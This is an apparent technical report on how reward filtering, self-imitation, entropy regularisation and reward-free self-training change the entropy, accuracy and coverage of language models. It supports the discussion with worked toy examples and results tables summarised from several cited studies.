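π(a|s, success) = π(a|s) r(a) / Σ_b π(b|s) r(b)

An exact refit on unlimited data makes the learner's distribution equal to this target. Suppose a model gives answers X, Y and W with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only W is wrong. The probabilities of the correct answers total 0.8, so the target is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for X, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for Y, and 0 for W. Entropy falls from 1.030 to 0.662 nats. The ratio of X to Y stays at 5 to 3 because the filter keeps every correct answer.

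This target is also the smallest change that makes the model always right. Let q be the filtered target, v the total probability of correct answers before training, and p any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖q) − log v

The divergence from the old policy is smallest at p = q, where it equals −log v, or 0.223 nats in the example.

Filtering can raise entropy as well as lower it. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and two correct answers 5% of the time each, filtering out the wrong answer leaves the correct ones at 50% each, and entropy rises from 0.394 to 0.693 nats.

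### How a yes/no reward runs out

After the exact refit, the model never answers W. Every sample in the next round passes the filter, so the loss is plain self-imitation again and the model learns nothing more from the fixed yes/no reward. With finite batches, further rounds only add drift between X and Y, and under exact refit 62.5% of runs end with the model always answering X.

The same holds for answers of many tokens, provided the full text determines whether the answer passes. To form the target, filtering then multiplies each token's probability by the chance of success after that token, divided by the chance of success before it. In practice, a loop needs more than one round because batches are finite and training stops short of an exact fit. Questions on which no sample succeeds contribute no data.

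A reward keeps changing the policy for more rounds if the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as it may for a robot or a web agent. Each exact refit then multiplies the odds of one action over another by the ratio of their success rates. If X succeeds 60% of the time and Y 90%, the probability of Y rises from 0.3 to 0.47 after one round, 0.57 after two and 0.97 after ten. The policy still ends up deterministic, but here its success rate rises as it loses entropy.

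### Small steps favour the likelier correct answer

An exact refit preserves the ratio of X to Y, but small gradient steps on fresh samples do not. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected change in the logit of answer a is α π(a)(r(a) − v), where α is the step size. This change is +0.10α for X, +0.06α for Y and −0.16α for W. X gains more than Y because the model samples it more often.

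On a fixed batch, this widening would later reverse, because the learner has to match the 5-to-3 ratio in the data. With fresh samples it doesn't reverse, because the new data come from a policy that already favours X more strongly. The gap keeps growing as long as the model makes any mistakes.

| Accuracy | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.030 |
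| 99% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.565 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.323 |
| 100%, by exact refit | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.662 |

The first three rows follow the expected gradient in very small steps, so they contain no sampling noise. X has all the probability in the limit even though Y is just as good, but convergence is extremely slow.

### Filters and weights in practice

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies the plain filter to many answers per question. Some programs also delete duplicates, so X and Y each count once however often the model produced them. The target then becomes an even split between X and Y, and the likelier answer loses its advantage.

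STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) applied the filter in a repeated loop to train a language model to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the texts that reach the known answer. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. Unlike filtering alone, the hints can add solutions that the model rarely or never produces unaided.

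With graded rewards, a program can weight samples instead of accepting or rejecting them. The policy loss in *Self-Imitation Learning* is

−log π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

where R is the total discounted reward after the stored action and V(s) is the agent's estimate. As V(s) rises towards the best stored R, all the weights shrink to zero. Unlike the yes/no filter, this loss therefore stops moving the policy once the reward has nothing more to teach, provided V is accurate.

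However, the loss can favour an action with occasional lucky returns over one with a higher mean return, and its theoretical justification assumes a deterministic environment. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, a risky one returns 3 or −2 with equal chance, and the policy chooses evenly between them. V is then 0.75. The safe action has a weight of 0.25 and the risky one an average weight of 1.125, although the risky action's mean return is 0.5, half that of the safe one.

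On 49 Atari games, adding this loss to a standard reinforcement learning agent raised the median score from 96% to 139% of the human level. On Venture, the agent never found a reward, so it had no success to imitate. On James Bond and Star Gunner, it learned quickly at first and then sometimes got stuck. Doing fewer self-imitation updates, or giving them less weight late in training, fixed this.

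Exponential advantage weighting keeps every sample and multiplies its loss by exp(A/β), where A is the advantage and β sets how selective the weighting is. Advantage-weighted regression, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a well-known example. On samples from π the target is

q*(a) = π(a) exp(A(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This q* solves a precise trade-off. For any distribution q,

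E_q[A] − β KL(q‖π) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

so q* gives the highest expected advantage after a charge of β for each nat of divergence from the old policy. A baseline that is constant within a state has no effect, since it multiplies all the weights equally. In the three-answer example with β = 1, one round gives 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. Later rounds approach the filtered target, and X and Y stay at 5 to 3 throughout.

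### Phasing self-imitation in

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* found that under plain replay, entropy collapsed early in training, when the model had barely learned to use its tools. Its remedy, SPEAR, starts with a small weight on the self-imitation loss and increases it during training. It also gives a separate reward for calling tools, which it gradually phases out.

SPEAR also discards a stored successful trajectory once its reward no longer exceeds the median of recent average rewards. A further rule leaves out some of the tokens whose log-probability is most strongly associated with their advantage, since these sharpen the policy most.

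On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 56.8% of tasks with GRPO, 74.2% with self-imitation added and 77.5% with the tool-call reward as well. On competition mathematics, self-imitation without the tool-call reward lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 64.7% to 63.8% but raised it on AIME 2025 from 54.0% to 56.9%.

### Training only on correct or only on incorrect answers

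A policy can also learn from its failures by making them less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared this with learning from successes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. One version reinforced only the correct answers, and another penalised only the incorrect ones. The table gives their Pass@k in per cent.

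| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained on correct answers improved on the first attempt but scored below the untrained model on MATH at k = 8. The model trained on incorrect answers improved about as much on the first attempt and did not score below the untrained model at k = 256. The AIME differences at k = 256 amount to only a few problems, since the set has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

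Entropy on held-out problems followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly with only correct answers, stayed close to its starting level with only incorrect answers, and was in between with GRPO.

Other experiments found similar effects on entropy, but their performance results differ more. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that entropy fell rapidly with positive samples and was higher with negative ones. But it reports that using either kind alone harms reasoning, and that negative-only training benefits only certain models. *EAPO* (2026) found the same entropy pattern for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. In both papers, positive-only training shortened the model's responses and negative-only training lengthened them. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of negative-only steps, but not when they kept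 a small weight on correct answers.

### Why the two halves behave differently

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by examining how a single update changes the logits. Reinforcing a correct token lowers the logits of all other tokens, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Penalising an incorrect token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain most.

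This is true of each update but not of the average. Positive-only training maximises the total probability of correct answers, and negative-only training minimises the total probability of incorrect ones. These totals sum to one, so the two objectives have the same gradient. Equivalently, rewards of 1 and 0 differ from 0 and −1 only by a constant baseline. Both methods therefore widen the gap between X and Y at the same average rate.

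The noise is very different. The table shows how much one sampled answer changes the logit of X minus the logit of Y.

| Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.040α | 0.87α |
| 0.2 (average reward subtracted) | −0.8 | 0.040α | 0.18α |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.044α | 0.12α |
| 0 | −1 | 0.040α | 0.08α |

Training with positive-only rewards moves the policy strongly towards each sample of X or Y, as plain self-imitation does. These updates continue even after the model has stopped making mistakes. Negative-only training has no data left at that point, and subtracting the average reward also stops the updates.

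Noise is probably not the whole explanation, since each batch contained thousands of answers. Zhu and colleagues also used clipping and took several updates per batch. In that setup, only the upper clipping limit applies to positive-only training, where it lowers entropy, and only the lower limit applies to negative-only training, where it raises entropy. Clipping would therefore produce the observed pattern even without noise, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

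Negative samples do not raise entropy as such. In the three-answer example, penalising W lowers entropy because W is the rarest answer.

### When a reward lowers entropy

The general rule appears in the analysis by Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. For a softmax policy with free logits, one small policy-gradient step changes entropy by approximately

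ΔH ≈ −α E[ π(a) L(a) A(a) ]

where L(a) is log π(a) minus its average under the policy, and A(a) is the advantage over the average reward. Entropy falls if the better actions tend to be those that the policy already favours, with likely actions counting most. The degree to which a policy gives higher probability to better actions is its confidence-correctness alignment.

The three-answer policy loses 0.032α nats of entropy per step when X and Y are correct, and would gain the same amount if only W were correct. Entropy therefore falls fastest in models that already answer most questions correctly. A policy with poor alignment first has to become less certain of its wrong answers.

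Two remedies follow from the formula. REPO subtracts a multiple of L(a) from the advantage, so that rare successes count for more than common ones. Its basic form is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus, but it needs only the probability of the sampled token instead of the whole vocabulary's. A controller doubles the multiple when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above. If entropy still rises, the controller reverses the multiple's sign. ADAPO instead keeps the lower clipping limit fixed and moves the upper one, allowing larger increases in the probability of rare actions when entropy is too low.

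Petrenko and colleagues also traced part of the entropy loss to rounding. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before it computes the ratio of new to old probability. The errors inflate the ratio on average, so updates reach the upper clipping limit too early. This affected fewer than 0.1% of tokens, yet when the researchers removed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, the entropy of one method, which had previously collapsed, rose rapidly.

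### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

An entropy bonus adds β times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(R/β). It makes X and Y equally likely, which removes the bias towards X, but it also makes all wrong answers equally likely, however absurd they are.

This can do serious harm when the vocabulary is large. Suppose two of 100,000 tokens earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy chooses a wrong token 69% of the time, and at β = 0.05 only 0.01% of the time. A fixed coefficient is therefore hard to choose. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that even a bonus small enough not to break the model could reduce performance as training went on. Its alternative, rewarding a whole group of answers if at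 least one is correct, worked better.

With a KL penalty, the best policy is the exponential-weighting formula with π replaced by the reference model (usually the model before training). Correct answers keep their original proportions, so X and Y return to a ratio of 5 to 3, and implausible tokens stay implausible. At β = 0.1, the three-answer policy would be wrong only 0.001% of the time.

In this small example the penalty does almost no harm, but a real model may need to find answers that the reference gives almost no probability. Petrenko and colleagues cite work showing that the penalty limits how much a policy can learn, and several recent methods have dropped it. Zhu and colleagues say its effect is often negligible at the small coefficients commonly used.

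### Is lost entropy the price of improvement?

Entropy often falls as accuracy rises during training, and part of that fall is unavoidable. In the three-answer example, a policy that is always right can have at most 0.693 nats of entropy, so reaching perfect accuracy from the original 1.030 nats means losing at least 0.336. But the gradient path had lost 0.707 nats by the time it reached 99.9% accuracy, so about half of its loss was unnecessary.

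Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training two Qwen3 models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. RLOO takes one update per batch and uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same task as the baseline. DAPO resembles GRPO but has a higher upper clipping limit. The scores are percentages of completed tasks, averaged over three runs, and the entropy changes are relative to the start of training.

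| Method | 8B: normal / challenge | 8B: entropy | 32B: normal / challenge | 32B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 53 / 32 | +4% | 77 / 61 | −36% |
| GRPO | 46 / 21 | −64% | 67 / 46 | −57% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 48 / 26 | −6% | 71 / 49 | +27% |
| GRPO with REPO | 49 / 25 | −9% | 73 / 54 | +7% |
| DAPO | 51 / 28 | +40% | 73 / 52 | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53 / 30 | −2% | 78 / 58 | +102% |

The Qwen3 models initially completed fewer than 10% of the normal tasks. With RLOO, the smaller model reached 53% while its entropy rose slightly, so a large improvement does not require losing entropy. GRPO reduced entropy the most and scored lowest on both models.

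Higher entropy does not reliably mean higher scores either. The larger model lost 36% of its entropy under RLOO and still scored near the top. On AIME problems, DAPO increased the same model's entropy about sixfold and had the lowest scores of the five methods tested. The effect of each method on entropy also depends on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-32B, entropy collapsed under RLOO but not under GRPO, the reverse of the result with the smaller Qwen3 model.

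Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy over the whole of training predicted test accuracy better than entropy at the end. This is a correlation between runs that also differed in other ways. A follow-up experiment gives more direct evidence that losing entropy can impair later learning. They continued training 8-billion-parameter models, already trained on either AIME or AppWorld, on the other task. The models first trained with GRPO learned much less in the second stage than those first trained with DAPO or REPO.

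## Language models trained on their own unchecked answers

Cold sampling moves a model towards the tokens it already favours, so without a reward, accuracy rises only if those tokens tend to lead to correct answers. (Worked figures without a named source are again this report's own calculations.)

### The covariance condition

Consider a model partway through an answer. Let p(a) be its probability for the next token a, and let V(a) be the chance that the answer ends up correct if the model writes a and then continues as it normally would. Sampling at temperature T replaces p with a distribution b proportional to p^α, where α = 1/T. Li and colleagues show that this changes the chance of a correct answer by

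E_b[V] − E_p[V] = Cov_p(V, p^(α−1)) / E_p[p^(α−1)]

The formula follows from writing E_b[V] as E_p[p^(α−1) V] / E_p[p^(α−1)] and subtracting E_p[V]. The denominator is always positive, so below temperature 1, success rises if more likely tokens are better on average and falls if they are worse.

For example, a policy might choose among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and be sampled at temperature 0.5. If only the first action is correct, the covariance is 0.084, the denominator is 0.46, and success rises from 0.60 to 0.78. If only the second action is correct, the policy's most probable action is wrong, so the covariance is −0.048 and success falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Each further round of cooling makes the wrong action more common.

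The change in success rate can also switch sign during training. Suppose the three actions lead to a correct answer 50%, 70% and 0% of the time. The success rate starts at 0.510 and rises to 0.528 after one exact refit at temperature 0.5, because the third action has nearly disappeared. The next refit lowers it to 0.511, because most of the probability it moves comes from the second action, the best of the three. In the limit, the policy always takes the first action and succeeds half the time, slightly less often than at the start.

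Li and colleagues calculate the change for a whole answer by adding up the changes at every piece of text the cold generator reaches, weighted by how often it reaches each one. A model can therefore be confidently wrong in some places and still improve overall.

Coverage can fall even when first answers improve. Suppose a model answers four questions, each with two possible answers, and is correct with probability 0.7 on three of them and 0.3 on the fourth. Sampling at temperature 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16. Average Pass@1 rises from 0.60 to 0.67, but average Pass@8 falls from 0.99 to 0.94, because all eight tries at the fourth question now fail 26% of the time instead of 6%.

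The covariance formula describes the samples, but a network trained on them may not behave as the formula predicts. In a network with shared weights, an update improves accuracy if it points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of accuracy. Li and colleagues note that a positive covariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

### Sharpening theory

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat sharpening as a way to move computation from answering time to training time. A user could draw many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest probability under the model. Training on answers chosen this way teaches the model to give them on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on nearly all questions, it puts nearly all its probability on the original model's most likely complete answer.

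Their simplest algorithm draws N answers per question, keeps the most likely one and fits the model to it by maximum likelihood. The model's most likely answer must be among the N draws, a requirement they call coverage. If that answer has a probability of 19%, 14 draws include it 95% of the time. If it has 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, finding it would take more than 10²² draws. They prove that the algorithm is essentially optimal when coverage is good, and that a reinforcement learning method with active exploration can avoid the requirement.

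The theory assumes that the network can represent the sharpened policy. It also uses the model's own probability as the measure of quality, so it proves that training can reach the most likely answer, but not that this answer is correct. Unlike this algorithm, the loop of Li and colleagues trains on every sample and sharpens each token's distribution separately, which does not always favour the most likely complete answer.

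### SePT on nine models

Li and colleagues call their loop Self-evolving Post-Training (SePT). Each round uses 128 mathematics questions. The sampling temperature starts low and rises to 1 over the first two passes through about 40,000 questions, then stays at 1 for a third pass.

They tested nine models on six mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC-23, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench and Minerva. Their summary score is the mean of Pass@1, Pass@8 and Pass@32, estimated from 32 answers to each question. Since lowering the temperature alone improves many models, they mainly compared each trained model with the original model at the temperature that gave the original its highest summary score. The trained models answered at temperature 1.

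The last two columns of the table give the change in Pass@1 and Pass@32 relative to the tuned original, in percentage points.

| Model | Original, T = 1 | Original, tuned T | SePT | Gain over tuned (95% interval) | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | +11.4 (8.5 to 14.2) | +16.8 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6 | 44.1 | 50.7 | +6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | +11.0 | +3.2 |
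| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 18.0 | 19.5 | +1.5 (−0.2 to 3.1) | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.9 | +1.2 (−0.6 to 3.1) | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.6 | 54.9 | 55.8 | +0.9 (−0.9 to 2.7) | +5.0 | −2.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 43.4 | 46.3 | 47.0 | +0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) | −1.5 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 53.6 | 54.1 | +0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 | +0.4 (−1.8 to 2.6) | 0.0 | +1.2 |
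| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.9 | 38.9 | 37.8 | −1.2 (−3.1 to 0.8) | −0.4 | −1.9 |

Only the two Qwen2.5 models at the top gained clearly on the summary score. The intervals for the other seven include zero, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored lower after training. Averaged over these seven, SePT scored 4.9 points above the original at temperature 1, but lowering the original's temperature gained 4.3 points without training, so training itself added little.

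Other gains were smaller, and some appeared at only one number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B improved on Pass@1 and Pass@8, and the intervals for both gains exclude zero. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.0 points at one attempt and lost 2.6 at 32, which is the usual pattern of sharpening. Phi-4-mini-Instruct changed in the opposite direction.

The comparison somewhat favours SePT. Li and colleagues chose both the original model's temperature and the trained model's checkpoint by their scores on the test benchmarks, and the intervals do not account for these choices. They also used one temperature for all three Pass@k scores, so part of the gain in Pass@32 may come from a baseline temperature that is too low for 32 attempts. However, the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not depend on one lucky run. Three runs with different question orders averaged 54.2, and another run, scored at its end rather than at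 a chosen checkpoint, reached 55.2.

GRPO, which rewards correct answers, still worked better on the same questions. It scored 59.1 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 35.6 with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and 41.2 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It drew eight answers per question and, for the first two models, used roughly nine to ten times as much computation per round.

Training on mathematics did not noticeably damage other abilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 34.9 on five general benchmarks before SePT and 35.0 after. In a separate run on general reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B's word-overlap score on questions that require facts from several documents rose from 11.7 to 14.4.

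### Ruling out a change of decoding temperature

Li and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that SePT did more to Qwen2.5-Math-7B than lower its temperature. The gain of 11.4 points is measured against a baseline with a tuned temperature. On a fixed set of 128 questions, they also tested the original model with top-k filtering, top-p filtering, both together and a lower temperature. Its Pass@1 ranged from 52.6% to 55.3%, against 75.4% for the trained model. The few changes in token ranking described earlier are further evidence.

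In a further experiment comparing generators, Li and colleagues trained a student on fresh answers from the frozen original, sampled at temperature 0.3. By the temperature-ratio target, this student should end up close to a cooled copy of the original. At temperature 1 it scored 50.2% on MATH-500, the same as the original at temperature 0.3. With eight attempts the scores were further apart, at 84.6% for the student and 79.2% for the original.

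They also ran the frozen generator with SePT's temperature schedule. The table gives MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 300 rounds, all at temperature 1.

| Source of the training answers | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| The student itself, updated every round (SePT) | 65.0 | 87.6 |
| Frozen original model | 40.7 | 85.2 |
| Frozen SePT model, with the student starting from the original weights | 64.9 | 86.4 |

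Most of the difference is in first answers. At eight attempts the gap is 2.4 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 5.4. In a longer run with another random seed, the student trained on the frozen original's answers fell to 31.7% after 900 rounds, while SePT reached 67.1%. The original scores 30.4% at temperature 1, so the student's score moved back towards the original's as the sampling temperature rose. Li and colleagues caution that their analysis does not show that the student's weights moved back too.

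The last row of the table shows that the SePT model's answers were useful training data in themselves, since the student inherited none of the SePT model's weights. Li and colleagues later graded 1,024 answers from each generator at temperature 0.3 and found that 49% of the SePT model's answers were correct, compared with 37% of the original model's.

The cold start also matters. With sampling and training both at temperature 1 throughout, the summary score was 44.6 instead of 55.0. That is still 6.4 points above the original model at temperature 1, although plain self-imitation should have no effect on average. Averaging the loss over tokens, which favours short answers, may contribute to this gain, as may selecting the best checkpoint.

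### What the trained model does differently

Part of the improvement comes from the SePT model finishing its answers properly more often. On the 128-question set, a program could extract a final answer from 81% of the original model's responses at temperature 0.3 and from 98% of the SePT model's. The average response length also fell from 1,095 tokens to 696, and far fewer responses reached the length limit. If the additional extractable answers were correct as often as the others, they would account for about 11 of the 21 points gained in Pass@1.

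Accuracy among extractable answers also rose, from 66% to 77%. Li and colleagues calculated that the original model would score at most 71.6% if every answer cut off by the length limit were counted as correct, still below the SePT model's 75.4%.

In another test, the original model was given up to the first 128 tokens of an answer and finished it at temperature 0.3. On 107 questions, it was right 57.8% of the time with no opening, 55.4% with its own openings, and 68.5% with SePT openings of the same length. With full-length openings, almost all of the advantage of SePT openings over the original model's own came from 19 questions. In 18 of them, the original model had begun to state a final answer within its short opening. On the other 88 questions, the advantage was 1.7 points, with an interval from −4.8 to 8.5. Much of what the model learned from SePT may therefore be to work through a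 problem before answering.

A model could improve by imitating wrong answers because an answer with a wrong final line can still contain a sensible setup, complete working and a clear ending. To test this, Li and colleagues changed one digit in the final answers of correct responses and trained on the result. Training made the wrong endings more likely, as expected, but it also made correct working on unseen questions more likely, by 0.0047 nats per token. Training on uncorrupted responses gave the same gain to two significant figures, and training only on the part containing the wrong answer gave none. The experiment measured likelihood, so it does not show that accuracy would rise.

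Overlap between training and test questions does not explain the difference between generators. On the 433 MATH-500 questions with no detected overlap, the student trained on the frozen SePT model's answers scored 24.7 points higher than the student trained on the frozen original's. Overlap with the models' pretraining data is harder to rule out, because the two clear gains are in the Qwen2.5 family, whose mathematics model can complete many MATH-500 problems from memory.

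### Simple self-distillation on code

Zhang and colleagues obtained larger and more consistent gains on programming problems, using the truncated sampling described earlier. They had the original model write one program for each of about 10,000 problems, removed empty and one-line responses without running any tests, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They did not use the fine-tuned model to generate more training data.

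The table gives their results on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent competition problems, in per cent.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
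| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

Pass@5 rose more than Pass@1 for all four Qwen models, so coverage widened as first answers improved. The effect was strongest on hard problems, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct's Pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and its Pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%. Llama and GPT-OSS gained more in Pass@1 than in Pass@5, and on an older set of problems GPT-OSS's Pass@5 fell by 1.3 points.

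Tuning the original models' temperature did not reproduce these gains. Across the temperatures tested, Pass@1 for the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct varied only between 41.3% and 43.5%, so training added 11.8 points over the best setting. The equivalent gain was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The last two gains are small enough that question sampling or the choice of settings could matter.

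Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperatures used to generate the data and to test the trained model. Without truncation, the score depended mainly on the product of the two temperatures, which explained about 75% of the variation, and it peaked when the product was near 1.2. The temperature-ratio target predicts this dependence on the product. For example, fitting samples drawn at temperature 2 halves the logits, and decoding at 0.6 then divides them by 0.6, so together they divide the original logits by 1.2. The best run in this sweep used truncation, sampling from the top 10 tokens at temperature 2. It was decoded at 1.1 and scored 49.7%.

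In an extreme case, the training responses were sampled at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of them contained no extractable code, and many of the others drifted into a mixture of languages. A model trained on this text still scored 48.1% with one attempt and 64.0% with five, which is 5.7 and 10.5 points above the original model. These are the best scores across a grid of checkpoints and decoding temperatures, but neighbouring settings came within one or two points.

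An exact fit to those samples would have been equivalent to changing the decoding temperature, so the gain must have come from how the shared weights fitted the data. The gain also depended on truncation at test time. Because the data contained so few correct programs, what the model learned was mostly not how to write them.

Li and colleagues tested SePT on the same 4-billion-parameter instruct model, with problems from the same collection but no truncation. Sampling started at temperature 1.2. After 32 updates, a combined score on LiveCodeBench and simpler Python tasks rose from 54.3% to 55.6%, and the interval for the difference was −0.35 to 3.0 points. In a repeat, the score rose by 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues used truncation for their main results and trained their instruct models for 2,500 updates. Either difference could explain their larger gain.

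### Minimising entropy directly

Li and colleagues compared likelihood training with direct entropy minimisation on the same text. They took answers from a frozen SePT model and used them to train two students, both starting from the original weights. One student maximised the likelihood of the recorded tokens, and the other minimised the entropy of its own next-token predictions at the same positions. On MATH-500, Pass@1 was 67.1% with likelihood training and 66.9% with entropy minimisation. Pass@8 was 87.4% with likelihood training and 83.2% with entropy minimisation, a difference of 4.2 points with an interval from 2.0 to 6.6.

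Coverage therefore fell more under the entropy loss than under the likelihood loss, as one would expect, since only the likelihood loss stops narrowing the model's distribution once it matches the spread of the data. The size of the gap may depend on the training settings, because the experiment used one learning rate and the training program shrank the entropy student's gradients on 82.5% of updates.

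Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, introduced the entropy-only method, EM-FT. The model writes one answer to each question, and training reduces its token entropy along that answer. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 40.2%, close to the 42.1% that GRPO reached with answer checking. However, its score on AIME fell from 15.6% to 14.4%, and the score of a related 7-billion-parameter coding model on LiveCodeBench fell from 18.4% to 17.2%.

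Li and colleagues ran EM-FT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their own questions and settings. It scored 51.3 on their summary measure, against 55.0 for SePT. Almost all the difference was in first answers, where EM-FT scored 29.9% and SePT scored 39.5%. EM-FT sampled at temperature 1 while SePT started at a lower temperature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their different losses.

#### Entropy and agreement as rewards

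Agarwal and colleagues also used low entropy as a reward in reinforcement learning. Rewarding the log-probability of the whole answer raised the mathematics average to 41.6%, and rewarding low entropy at each token raised it to 42.9%. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* had found that a log-probability reward made answers short and inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues stopped training early using a validation set, which may have prevented this.

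RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, also rewards only the model's confidence, and some of its gains may come from better formatting.

Another option is to reward agreement between answers. Agarwal and colleagues sampled four answers and rewarded each one by the fraction of the four that gave the same answer, which raised the average to 40.7%. Only the final answer has to match, so the model can still word its reasoning in different ways. EMPO, a 2025 method, extends the idea by grouping answers by meaning, so it minimises entropy over meanings instead of tokens. Both methods reinforce a wrong answer if it is the most common one.

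#### A single training question

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, reduced the training set to one question, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten update steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers to this question raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 29.2% to 51.1%. The benchmarks included logic puzzles, where the score rose from 1.0% to 17.4%, and short programming tasks, where it rose from 48.9% to 65.1%.

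As with SePT, a general change in how the model writes and finishes answers is a more plausible explanation than new programming knowledge, which one physics question could hardly have taught it.

The headline figure should also be discounted somewhat. Results with identical settings differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds, and Gao and colleagues preferred a training temperature of 0.5 for their final results because its larger spread produced higher peaks. Their method of choosing the question also requires an answer key, because it selects questions that the model answers correctly on only some attempts.

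### Long training and overconfidence

Gains from training without rewards tend to come early. Gao and colleagues found that average accuracy peaked at about step 10 and then declined, while the entropy loss kept falling. They call this overconfidence. Raising the decoding temperature after this training also reduced accuracy, whereas it often improved accuracy in models trained with rewards for correct answers.

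Li and colleagues' code experiments show the same pattern for likelihood training. In one run, which sampled just below temperature 1, the model's entropy at fixed positions in the original model's responses fell from 0.205 to 0.068 nats after 64 rounds. The average negative log-likelihood of those responses rose from 0.373 to 0.691 nats per token. The texts stayed the same, so these changes came from sharpening in the model itself. Its combined code score ended near 49.5%, below the tuned original's 54.3%.

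Sampling above temperature 1 did even more damage over the same number of rounds. The run that had gained 1.3 points after 16 rounds fell to 26.6% after 64. Training on such samples pushes a model towards higher entropy, so sharpening cannot be the only way long self-training fails.

Other work suggests that the problem is common. Li and colleagues cite *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026) as reporting that rewards from the model's own signals produce early gains followed by decline. Zhang and colleagues describe collapse under extended training as a known problem with majority-vote and entropy rewards. The training loss keeps improving after accuracy starts to fall, so a developer without labelled examples cannot reliably tell when to stop.

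### Dependence on the starting model

Llama models gained much less than Qwen models in the mathematics experiments. Agarwal and colleagues applied EM-FT to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 19.6% to 20.5%, although its Minerva score fell from 22.4% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning with checked answers reached an average of 25.6%. Gao and colleagues measured a rise from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

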